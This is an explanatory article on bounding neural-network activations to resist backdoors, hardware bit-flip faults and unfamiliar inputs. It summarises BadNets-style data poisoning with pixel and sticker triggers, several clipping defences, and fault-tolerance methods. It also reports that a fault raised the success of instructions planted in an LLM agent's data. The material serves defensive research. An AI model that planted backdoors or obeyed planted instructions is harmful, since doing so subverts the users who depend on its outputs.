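# Bounding hidden-layer activations in neural networks: clipping, normalisation and tail shaping against backdoors, faults and outliers

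## Hidden activations, outliers and the ways of bounding them

A neural network computes its answer in stages, and each stage passes a list of numbers to the next. Activation bounding techniques limit how large or small those numbers can become. Engineers usually add the limits after training, without changing the network's other settings. They choose the limits by running a modest sample of trusted inputs through the network and recording the intermediate values. The limits should leave ordinary computation alone and weaken the effect of values far outside the usual range. Such values can come from a hardware fault that corrupts a stored number, an input unlike anything in the training data, or a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in the network.

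### Layers, activations and logits

The stages of a network are its layers, and each layer consists of neurons. In the notation that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) use in *BadNets*, layer i computes

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the list of numbers from the previous layer. For the first layer, it is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. The weights w_i and biases b_i are constants learned in training, and φ is a simple non-linear function applied to each sum separately. The numbers in a_i are the layer's activations, one for each neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, many neurons apply the same small grid of weights at different places in the image. These neurons form a channel, and their outputs form a feature map, which shows where a certain pattern occurs.

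A very common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Its output has no upper limit. Two older functions are bounded on both sides. The sigmoid keeps its output between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) keeps it between −1 and 1. Both make networks harder to train than ReLU does. For large inputs the sigmoid's curve is almost flat, as Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) explain in *Batch Normalization*, so the correction signal that travels back through it nearly vanishes and the weights behind it hardly change. Farhadi, Partovi Nia and Lodi (2019), in *Activation Adaptation in Neural Networks*, give this problem as a reason to work on unbounded functions as well as bounded ones.

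The last layer produces one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit is the network's prediction. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a bias. An activation z with weight w adds w × z to the logit, and if z is large enough, this term outweighs all the others combined.

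*When Neurons Fail* (2017) proves that if a network approximates a function to within an error ε, a single neuron can push the output outside that error, provided it can send arbitrary values and the connections can carry values of any size. The neuron only has to send a value larger than ε plus whatever the remaining neurons can offset. Adding more healthy neurons does not help. The lemma concerns a worst case, and a real trigger or fault may never produce so large a value, but it shows why a limit matters. If an activation cannot exceed u, it can add at most w × u to a score through a positive weight w.

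### Backdoors, triggers and three measures

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing will miss the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on finding and removing backdoors, makes this normal behaviour part of its definition.

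Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training data. They added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of a random share of images in a set of handwritten digits, changed those images' labels to the attacker's choice, and trained on the mixture. That corner was always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could trigger the backdoor by accident. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Across these pairings, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel, and its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data.

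A second network classified American traffic signs, and its trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the version without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

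Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. To test whether the size of these activations mattered, they kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on Swedish signs, as a later user might. Accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6%. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining lowered it to 45.1%, and multiplying by 100 lowered it to 30.8%, so larger activations strengthened the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3% and 59.4%, so the neurons were probably slightly active on clean inputs too.

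Later defences start from the finding that triggers tend to inflate activations beyond their clean range, and papers on them report three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Source accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, so a stop sign with a sticker counts only if the model classifies it as a stop sign. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) abbreviates source accuracy as PACC, and *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it SIA.

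Wang and colleagues give typical figures for an undefended network, using CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 3 × 3 pixel patch as the trigger. The average attack success rate was 99.41%, clean accuracy 91.63% and source accuracy 0.57%. A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero, raises source accuracy towards clean accuracy, and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. A low attack success rate is not enough on its own, because if the attacker's target is "frog" and the defended network labels every triggered dog as a cat, the attack has failed but the network still misclassifies those pictures.

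### Clipping, with and without standardising

The simplest bound is a hard clip from above, min(z, u), which replaces any activation z larger than the bound u with u. Wang and colleagues give each neuron its own bound, except that neurons in the same feature map share one.

If a neuron's activations on clean data have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its weight in the target class's logit is 2, it contributes 2 to that logit on a typical clean input. A trigger that drives the activation to 6.0 raises the contribution to 12. Bounding the activation at 2.5, three standard deviations above the mean, cuts that contribution to 5.

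Whether clipping changes the prediction depends on the other terms. Suppose the rest of the target logit sums to 1 and the true class scores 9. On a clean input, the target class scores 3 and loses by 6. The trigger raises its score to 13, so it wins by 4, but with the bound in place it scores only 6 and loses by 3. If the true class scored 5, the target class would still win by 1 despite the bound. A clipped neuron stays at its upper bound, so if a backdoor drives many neurons to their bounds at once, their remaining contributions can add up.

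ReLU outputs are never negative, so they need only an upper bound. A leaky ReLU passes on a fraction of each negative value. When Wang and colleagues built a network with leaky ReLUs that passed on a tenth of each negative value, the trigger produced unusually large positive and negative values. Such a network needs a two-sided clip, max(l, min(z, u)), which returns l for anything below l and u for anything above u.

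Channels differ in their usual range, so a single pair of numbers will not suit them all. One remedy is to standardise first. Subtract a location m, which marks the centre of the channel's clean values, and divide by a scale s, which measures their spread. The result, (z − m)/s, counts how many units of spread separate the activation from its centre, and the same limit can then apply everywhere. Li and colleagues write the combined operation as

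h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), ν)

where μ and σ are the location and scale, and the tail parameters ω and ν are the highest and lowest standardised values allowed.

If the limits are plus and minus k, and the operation afterwards multiplies by s and adds m to restore the original units, the whole procedure is an ordinary two-sided clip:

m + s × clip((z − m)/s, −k, k) = clip(z, m − ks, m + ks)

The identity follows from three cases. If z lies above m + ks, its standardised value exceeds k, the clip returns k, and restoring the units gives m + ks. If z lies below m − ks, the same steps give m − ks. In between, the clip changes nothing and restoring the units returns z. The neuron in the example goes from 6.0 to 10 standardised units, is clipped to 3, and returns to 2.5. The identity holds only when s is positive and the same m and s are used in both directions. Using a different pair to restore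 the units also shifts or rescales values within the bounds.

### What batch normalisation already does

Many image networks already standardise their activations. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced to make training faster, computes

y = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

for each channel, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images, taken over every position in the feature map. After training they are stored constants. The operation is then a fixed linear function, as Ioffe and Szegedy point out, and a linear function bounds nothing. An activation ten standard deviations from the mean goes in, and one ten standard deviations from the mean comes out.

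A defender can still use the stored numbers. On the training data, y has mean β and a standard deviation close to |γ|, so the defender can read off a location and a scale for every channel without any clean data. Batch normalisation normally sits just before the ReLU, and if nothing else enters in between, a non-negative upper bound has the same effect on either side of the ReLU. One reason for caution is that an attacker who poisoned the training set has also contributed to the stored mean and variance.

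Transformers, the architecture of most language models, mainly use layer normalisation or a simplified form, RMSNorm. Both compute their statistics separately for each token (a word or piece of a word) from that token's activations, so a very large value increases the number it is divided by. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted inputs against outputs for layer normalisation in three trained transformers. In the deeper layers, the points often fell along an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay on its nearly straight middle stretch, and the layers pulled the few extreme inputs much closer to the rest.

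### Smooth squashes

That S shape is close to the curve of tanh, and Zhu and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers with γ × tanh(αx) + β, where the network learns α, γ and β. This smooth squash scales small values almost proportionally, compresses larger ones progressively, and keeps the tanh term between −1 and 1. Using the location and scale from the earlier example gives the squash 1.0 + 1.5 × tanh((z − 1.0)/1.5). It has the same ceiling of 2.5 as the hard clip, but it also changes ordinary values, which the clip leaves unchanged.

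| Activation | After a hard clip at 2.5 | After the smooth squash |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.14 |
| 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

The hard clip and the squash give the triggered activation almost the same value. The hard clip leaves activations up to 2.5 unchanged, while the squash lowers an activation of 2.5 by 0.36. But the squash maps different inputs to different outputs and has no sharp corner, which suits training.

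A network trained with a squashing function from the start can adapt its weights to it. Zhu and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer image classifier reached 82.5% accuracy with tanh and 82.3% with layer normalisation. LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters had the same average score on 15 tasks with tanh as with normalisation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that replacing normalisation with tanh also lowered the largest activations in a smaller LLaMA model. These results do not apply to a squashing function added to a network after training, because the network's weights fit the unsquashed values.

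Released models use the same method on logits. A language model's final layer produces one logit for each possible next token. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes capping these logits with the function c × tanh(logit/c), where c = 30, so a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 100 becomes 29.9. It uses c = 50 in the attention layers, where logits determine how strongly one token draws on another. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model for mathematical reasoning, describes a shifted sigmoid that keeps output logits between 0 and 23, and says its purpose is stable training. Capping the final logits this way limits how far the largest can exceed the others, but cannot change which one is largest, because the function always increases. Bounds on hidden activations can change which logit is largest, because they act before the network computes the logits.

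### Measuring the centre and the spread

The mean and standard deviation are the most familiar measures of location and scale, but outliers can easily distort both. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, are more robust. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) compares such measures by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing a single value can do this to the mean or standard deviation, while the median and MAD can tolerate the replacement of up to about half the data. For Gaussian data, 1.4826 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation, a conversion that *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) uses.

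Suppose a neuron's clean activations are 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. The mean and the median are both 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the MAD is 0.2. The mean plus three standard deviations gives a bound of 2.2, and the median plus three times the converted MAD gives 1.9. If an outlier of 6.0 replaces the 1.6, the first bound rises to 8.1, which is too high to limit the outlier, while the second stays at 1.9.

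If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on more than half of the clean inputs, its median and MAD are both zero. A bound computed from them is also zero, so it clips every positive output to zero. A percentile avoids this if it is high enough to fall among the non-zero values. A bound at the 99th percentile clips at most 1% of the clean activations, whatever their distribution. But estimating a high percentile requires a lot of data, since fifty values contain almost no information about the top 0.1%.

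### How much of the tail a bound cuts off

A bound of "mean plus k standard deviations" clips a share of clean activations that depends on the tail, the part of the distribution far from its centre. For a Gaussian, 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. The share can be far larger for other distributions, but by Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the values in any distribution lie at least k standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for k = 3.

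*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof that a standardised variable Z is at least k with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), for any positive k. Standardised means that Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Whenever Z is at least k, (1 + kZ)/(1 + k²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability that Z is at least k therefore cannot exceed the average of that square. The average of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + k², because Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1. Dividing by (1 + k²)² gives the bound.

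Exactly one distribution reaches the limit for a given k. For k = 3 it takes the value 3 with probability one tenth and −1/3 with probability nine tenths. A ReLU neuron that outputs 10 on one input in ten and zero on the rest has this shape. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so the three-deviation bound is exactly 10. If the neuron responds to only one input in twenty, the bound drops to about 7.0 and clipping reduces every response by 30%. At one in a hundred, the bound is about 3.1 and the reduction is 69%. The rule therefore most strongly affects neurons that detect something rare and legitimate, which are difficult to distinguish on clean data from neurons that serve a backdoor.

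Most neurons are less extreme. Ion and colleagues' table of limits gives at most 4.4% at three deviations for a distribution with a single peak, and at most 5.6% for a symmetric one. The single-peak limit covers a ReLU neuron whose values pile up at zero and thin out steadily above it. Ioffe and Szegedy argue that the values entering a ReLU are likely to be closer to a Gaussian than those leaving it, and Li and colleagues expect the activations in their own setting to be non-Gaussian.

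The assumed shape of the activation distribution can determine whether a bound has any effect. Suppose a defender accepts clipping 1% of clean activations. If those activations are Gaussian, the bound can be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.2 for the neuron with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5. With no assumption about the shape, Cantelli's inequality requires 9.95 standard deviations. The bound is then 5.97, so clipping barely changes the triggered value of 6.0.

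## Clipping values corrupted by hardware faults

A bound too loose to weaken a backdoor trigger can still remove almost all of a hardware fault's effect. One wrong bit can turn an ordinary number into one of around 10^38, far above any limit fitted to clean data. Cosmic radiation, ageing chips and low voltages cause such errors. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit in a block but not several, and it does not cover mistakes in the processor's arithmetic. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 processors in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions.

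### How one flipped bit becomes a huge activation

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.f

where e is the whole number that the exponent bits encode and f stands for the fraction bits. The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^−1, so e is 126. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to e and multiplies the number by 2^128. The same flip has quite different effects on other numbers.

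| Value before | Exponent bits before | Exponent bits after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 01111110 | 11111110 | about 2.55 × 10^38 |
| 1.0 | 01111111 | 11111111 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 01111111 | 11111111 | not a number (NaN) |
| 3.0 | 10000000 | 00000000 | about 5.9 × 10^−39 |

The floating-point format reserves the all-ones exponent for infinity and NaN. A rule that replaces z whenever z > u replaces positive infinity but leaves NaN in place, because the comparison is false when z is NaN. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so the error spreads through the next layer. A protected network therefore needs a separate check for NaN.

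Other flips do much less harm. Ko and colleagues show that a sign flip changes a number by twice its size, and a flipped fraction bit changes it by at most half. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) found that the weights of three image classifiers clustered around zero and that their top exponent bit was always 0. When they flipped single random bits in those weights, flipping the top exponent bit caused more than 99% of the silent errors, which are wrong answers without a crash or a warning.

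### FT-ClipAct: zero above a threshold

In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) flipped random bits in the memory that holds a network's weights, one layer at a time. As the fault rate rose, the layer's largest activations grew. Their remedy changes only the activation functions.

The first step is profiling. The defender runs part of the validation set through the network and records the largest activation in each layer, ACT_max. The second step replaces each ReLU with

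f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

where T starts at ACT_max. The paper calls this a clipped activation, although an ordinary clip would return T for anything above T. Hoang and colleagues took the idea of returning zero from pruning and dropout, two techniques that remove neurons from a network, usually without much harm.

The third step searches for a better T in each layer. For every candidate threshold, the defender injects faults at a range of rates, plots accuracy against the fault rate, and uses the area under the curve as the score. The first round divides the interval from 0 to ACT_max into three equal parts and scores the four boundary points. If ACT_max is 9, these are 0, 3, 6 and 9. If 6 scores best, the next round covers the interval from 3 to 9 and tries 3, 5, 7 and 9. The search stops when neighbouring scores hardly differ or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Hoang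 and colleagues found that the best threshold always lay below ACT_max, so clipping a few of the largest clean activations improves the score. The result depends on which fault rates the defender simulates.

The tests used two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, with separate images for choosing the thresholds and measuring the final accuracy. At a fault rate of 10^−5, or one flipped bit in 100,000, the protected VGG-16 was on average 68.92 percentage points more accurate than the unprotected one. VGG-16 was 82.8% accurate without faults, so the unprotected network's accuracy must have fallen close to chance.

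At low fault rates, average accuracy understates the benefit of clipping. At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−8, accuracy fell to 13.66% in the worst of AlexNet's 50 unprotected runs but stayed near the fault-free 72.8% in the worst protected run.

### Ranger: back to the bound

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) uses ordinary clipping. Its tool, Ranger, sets the bound to the largest activation in 20% of the training data.

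Ranger also protects the operations between activation functions. Suppose a pooling operation that outputs its largest input sits between a ReLU layer with a bound of 10 and another with a bound of 1,000. A fault raises the pooling output from 2 to 1,026. If only the ReLUs have bounds, the error can reach every channel of the next layer, where the bound allows values up to 1,000. Without a fault, the pooling output cannot exceed the largest input, so Ranger applies the bound of 10 there as well.

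Across six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of faults that caused silent errors from 14.92% to 0.44%. It did not reduce fault-free accuracy in any of them, and it increased arithmetic by an average of 0.53% across these classifiers and two steering networks. In one steering network, the share of faults that caused silent errors fell less, from 20.42% to 7.35%. That network computed the steering angle in radians through a function that turned small input errors into large output errors.

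These tests were fairly favourable to the method. Chen and colleagues flipped one bit in the result of a calculation, not in a stored weight, and they left out the last layer, where a bound does not help. They also used fixed-point numbers, which cannot get nearly as large as 10^38.

### Weight faults and neuron faults

Geissler and colleagues compared Ranger and zeroing, which they call Clipper, with three methods of their own.

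Backflip tries to infer which bit flipped from the size of the corrupted activation. Flipping the second exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2^64, so an activation that started below the bound T can exceed T × 2^64 only if the top exponent bit flipped. In that case the original was below 2, and Backflip returns 0. If the corrupted value is between 2T and T × 2^64, the original may have been above or below 2, and Backflip returns 2. If it is between T and 2T, Backflip returns T.

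FmapAvg finds the feature maps in the layer that contain no out-of-range values and averages them. It replaces each out-of-range value with this average at the same position. FmapRescale tries to preserve the differences between out-of-range values. For x above the upper bound T_up, in a feature map f, it returns

T_low + (x − min f) × (T_up − T_low) / (max f − min f)

where T_low is the lower bound.

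The researchers derived activation bounds from 143,000 training images and tested ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet on 1,000 others, flipping one or ten sign or exponent bits at a time. A weight fault stayed in place while the network classified all 1,000 images, and they repeated this for 500 sets of faults. A neuron fault corrupted an activation for one image only. The silent-error rate is the share of images that the network classified correctly without the fault but wrongly with it.

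| Method | Replacement | Silent errors, weight faults | Silent errors, neuron faults | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | at least 50% with ten faults | at least 32% with ten faults | none |
| Clipper | zero | about 1% or less | below 0.5% | low, three operations |
| Backflip | 0, 2 or the bound | about 1% or less | below 0.5% | moderate |
| FmapAvg | average of intact maps | about 1% or less | low for one fault, higher for ten | high |
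| Ranger | the bound | highest of the five | low, except in AlexNet | lowest, one operation |
| FmapRescale | rescaled value | between Ranger and the rest | highest of the five | highest |

The costs are a ranking by complexity, since Geissler and colleagues considered measured times too dependent on the software.

Weight faults do more damage than neuron faults because a convolutional layer reuses each weight across the image, so one corrupted weight can distort a whole feature map, while a neuron fault starts with a single value. Ranger may then set much of the distorted map to the layer's bound. These bounds ranged from 20 to 360 in VGG-16 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet, but only from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50, which probably helps explain why Ranger did worst in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

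The harmful bits also differ between weights and activations. Activations vary more than weights, and any activation of 2 or more already has its top exponent bit set to 1, so flips in lower bits can enlarge it. Flips in the top exponent bit caused 96% of the silent errors from neuron faults in ResNet-50, but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

Bounds can also help detect faults, because about 99% or more of the silent errors in every network came with at least one out-of-range activation. Geissler and colleagues counted NaN and infinity separately, assuming that the system would notice them and either repeat the calculation or switch to a backup. With ten weight faults, these failures affected 22% of images in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, and the bounds did not reduce them. In ResNet-50, the bounds reduced them from 15% to 0.2%.

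To distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones, the researchers also tested ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images. They counted an error as critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car. Bounding the activations reduced critical errors by at least as large a proportion as errors overall.

### Zero, the bound or an average

The best replacement for an out-of-bound activation is the value closest to what it would have been without the fault. Suppose a layer's bound is 45 and a fault pushes an activation of 1 above it. Replacing the corrupted value with zero leaves an error of 1, while replacing it with the bound leaves an error of 44. But if a clean input produces an activation of 50 without any fault, zero leaves an error of 50 and the bound leaves an error of 5.

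Replacing out-of-range values with zero therefore suits networks where nearly all such values are faults, as in the image classifiers. In VGG-16, Chen and colleagues found clean values above the bound in only 5 of 50,000 cases. The case for averaging is weaker because FmapAvg needs intact feature maps, has more overhead than Clipper, and did worse when there were many neuron faults.

Another way to reduce the error is to lower the bound. A layer-wide bound has to accommodate the layer's most active neuron, which leaves it far too high for the others. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, gave every neuron its own bound λ and returned zero above it. A sudden drop to zero gives training no usable slope at the bound, so they used a smooth version that, for positive inputs, amounts to

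x / (1 + e^(k(x − λ)))

where a larger positive k makes the drop steeper. Each λ starts at the neuron's largest activation on the training data. A short extra round of training then adjusts only the bounds, with a penalty on the average of λ² that pushes them down. This took about 4 minutes for VGG-16, whose original training had taken 60.

VGG-16 reached 93.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without faults. At a fault rate of 3 × 10^−6 in the stored parameters, its accuracy was 90.28% with FitAct and 61.63% with FT-ClipAct. Ranger gave almost no protection, which Ghavami and colleagues attribute to the large bound it passes on to later layers. FitAct increased the running time by 5% to 11%.

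FT-ClipAct did much worse in tests by Ghavami and colleagues than in its own paper, even though their fault rate was lower. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because these tests used 32-bit fixed-point numbers and a more accurate VGG-16, and the faults could also corrupt the bounds.

### Transformers and language models

Methods that bound only the activation functions work less well in transformers, where attention layers can spread one corrupted value to many others. *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) added bounds to the linear layers inside the attention blocks of two object detectors, and replaced out-of-range values, infinity and NaN with zero. In DINO-DETR, faulty detections caused by neuron faults fell to nearly 0%, and those caused by weight faults fell below about 3%. Zeroing worked less well in Lite-DETR, where the best combination replaced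 out-of-range values with zero after activation functions and with the bound in the attention layers. This cut faulty detections caused by neuron faults from 4.5% to 0.5%.

For generative language models, *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recommends always replacing out-of-range values with the bound rather than zero. These models produce some very large activations in normal operation, and setting those to zero can spoil the answer. FT2 does replace NaN with zero, because a transformer adds each block's input back to its output, which restores most of the lost information.

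Fitting the bounds in advance is also harder for language models. Profiling with 20% of a training set took up to 217.5 hours on one A100 GPU, and suitable data may not exist. With bounds fitted on other datasets, OPT-6.7B got 1.09% to 1.81% of its previously correct answers wrong even without a fault. Badly fitted bounds can therefore do as much harm as single-bit faults, which caused errors at a rate of 0.92% to 3.03% in unprotected models.

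FT2 avoids profiling by recording each layer's smallest and largest values while the model generates the first token of its answer. It doubles these limits and applies them to the remaining tokens. Without the doubling, the limits clipped so many normal values in Qwen2-7B that errors increased. To save time, FT2 protects a linear layer only if no activation function or scaling operation comes between it and the next linear layer, since either would shrink a huge value.

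Sun and colleagues injected more than 11 million faults, one during the calculation of each answer, into seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters. The average silent-error rate was 2.83% with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper and 0.25% with FT2. Bounds from full profiling gave a slightly lower rate, 0.204%. FT2 reduced silent errors by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time.

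FT2's weak point is the first token, which has no limits to protect it. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the first token took less than 9% of the running time and faults confined to it caused few errors once NaN values were corrected. But Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that reading the prompt and generating the first token are among the more vulnerable stages. A fault there can corrupt the stored context that every later token uses. They propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which would partly cover this gap.

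FT2 also relies on error correction to protect the memory. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that protection fails by flipping two bits in one random weight of the models behind LLM agents. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on smart-home tasks fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output grew by 51.3%, largely because some faults made it repeat one token until it reached the output limit. Other faults produced fluent but wrong actions. One raised the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data from 31% to 43% without lowering the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. The experiments did not include activation bounds, and a fault this subtle may not push any activation out of range.

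RangeGuard builds the protection into the memory. When the hardware stores a value, it works out which of, say, 16 ranges the value belongs to and saves a short error-correcting code for the range labels. If a value comes back in the wrong range, the code recovers the right label and the hardware substitutes a typical value from that range. RangeGuard can therefore repair a change from 0.5 to 4, which an activation bound would miss if both values are normal. It cannot detect an error made before the value reached memory.

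Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in both weights and activations. Without protection, most runs of the language model Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing when one bit in a billion was wrong, a rate that had almost no effect on ResNet-50. With RangeGuard, the language model remained accurate at one wrong bit in a million and lost only a little accuracy at one in 100,000.

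## Truncating features to detect unfamiliar inputs: ReAct and BATS

A network can also produce extreme activations on working hardware when an input is unlike its training data. An image classifier has to choose one of its classes even for a picture that belongs to none of them, and it often does so confidently. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs so that a person or a backup system can handle them. From 2021, several detectors clipped hidden activations at bounds fitted to clean data, much as the backdoor defences of 2023 did.

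### Scoring an input by its energy

A detector needs a score that is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The largest softmax probability is an obvious candidate, but it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 99.96%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also reflects how large the logits are:

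S(x) = log(exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

Here f_1 to f_K are the logits of the K classes. The energy is −S, so a high score means low energy. When one logit is well above the rest, S is almost equal to it, so S is about 10 and 5 for the two sets of logits above. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a probability of 1.00 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The two images had scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

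The detector accepts an input if its score exceeds a threshold. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. This share is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), and lower is better. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 33.01%.

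The score S follows the largest logit, so a few very large activations can give an unfamiliar input a high score. Clipping can address this weakness.

### ReAct: one ceiling for the whole layer

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the penultimate layer (the last hidden layer before the logits) of a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet pictures, every neuron had nearly the same mean activation. On pictures of plants and animals outside those classes, most neurons had modest means and a few had very high ones. The distribution of these means had a long right tail in all four unfamiliar datasets tested.

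ReAct replaces every activation z in this layer with min(z, c) and computes the logits and the energy score from the result. All neurons share the bound c, which is a percentile of the layer's activations on clean data, usually the 90th.

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation helps cause the peaks. Its stored means and variances can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar image. To test this, they recomputed the statistics on a batch of unfamiliar images, and the peaks disappeared. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Recomputing the statistics raised AUROC on the plant and animal images from 89.95% to 99.59%, while ReAct reached 96.22%. A real detector cannot use this remedy because it would need a batch of inputs already known to be unfamiliar.

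Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because networks with other kinds of normalisation had similar peaks. ReAct also helped in those networks, cutting FPR95 from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation and from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation.

### How much clipping lowers a skewed mean

Clipping at c removes z − c from each activation above c and leaves the others alone. To calculate the average reduction on familiar inputs, Sun and colleagues assume that activations follow a Gaussian with centre μ and spread σ, with negative values set to zero. The reduction is then

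σφ(a) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point. For unfamiliar inputs, they use a skewed version of the curve. If its right half is stretched by a factor t, the reduction becomes

t²σφ(a/t) − t(c − μ)(1 − Φ(a/t))

Setting t = 1 gives the symmetric formula again. Stretching has a double effect, because values on the right lie further from the centre and there are more of them. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the formulas give these average reductions:

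| Spread σ | Symmetric, t = 1 | Skewed, t = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.137 |
| 1.0 | 0.198 | 0.481 |

At the smaller spread, clipping lowers the mean of skewed activations by more than three times as much as the mean of symmetric ones. When an unfamiliar input's activations are both skewed and more spread out, clipping lowers their mean by over eleven times as much as it does for the familiar input in the top left cell.

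The larger reduction carries over to the logits if each class's weights add up to a positive number. Sun and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. But it does change the energy score, so the proof applies less directly to that score. They also say that the condition is not necessary in their experiments, and the evidence for ReAct comes mainly from those experiments.

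### ImageNet results and the choice of percentile

The main test used the ImageNet ResNet-50 and four sets of unfamiliar pictures whose categories don't overlap with ImageNet's: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need real examples of unfamiliar inputs.

ReAct reduced the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. The drop was largest on iNaturalist, from 55.72% to 20.38%, and smallest on Textures, from 53.72% to 47.30%. In MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, the average fell from 62.39% to 45.02%. Clipping earlier layers worked less well, probably because they detect edges and colours that familiar and unfamiliar pictures share.

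The percentile matters a great deal, both for detection and for clean accuracy:

| Percentile | Bound c | Average FPR95 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 1.22% |

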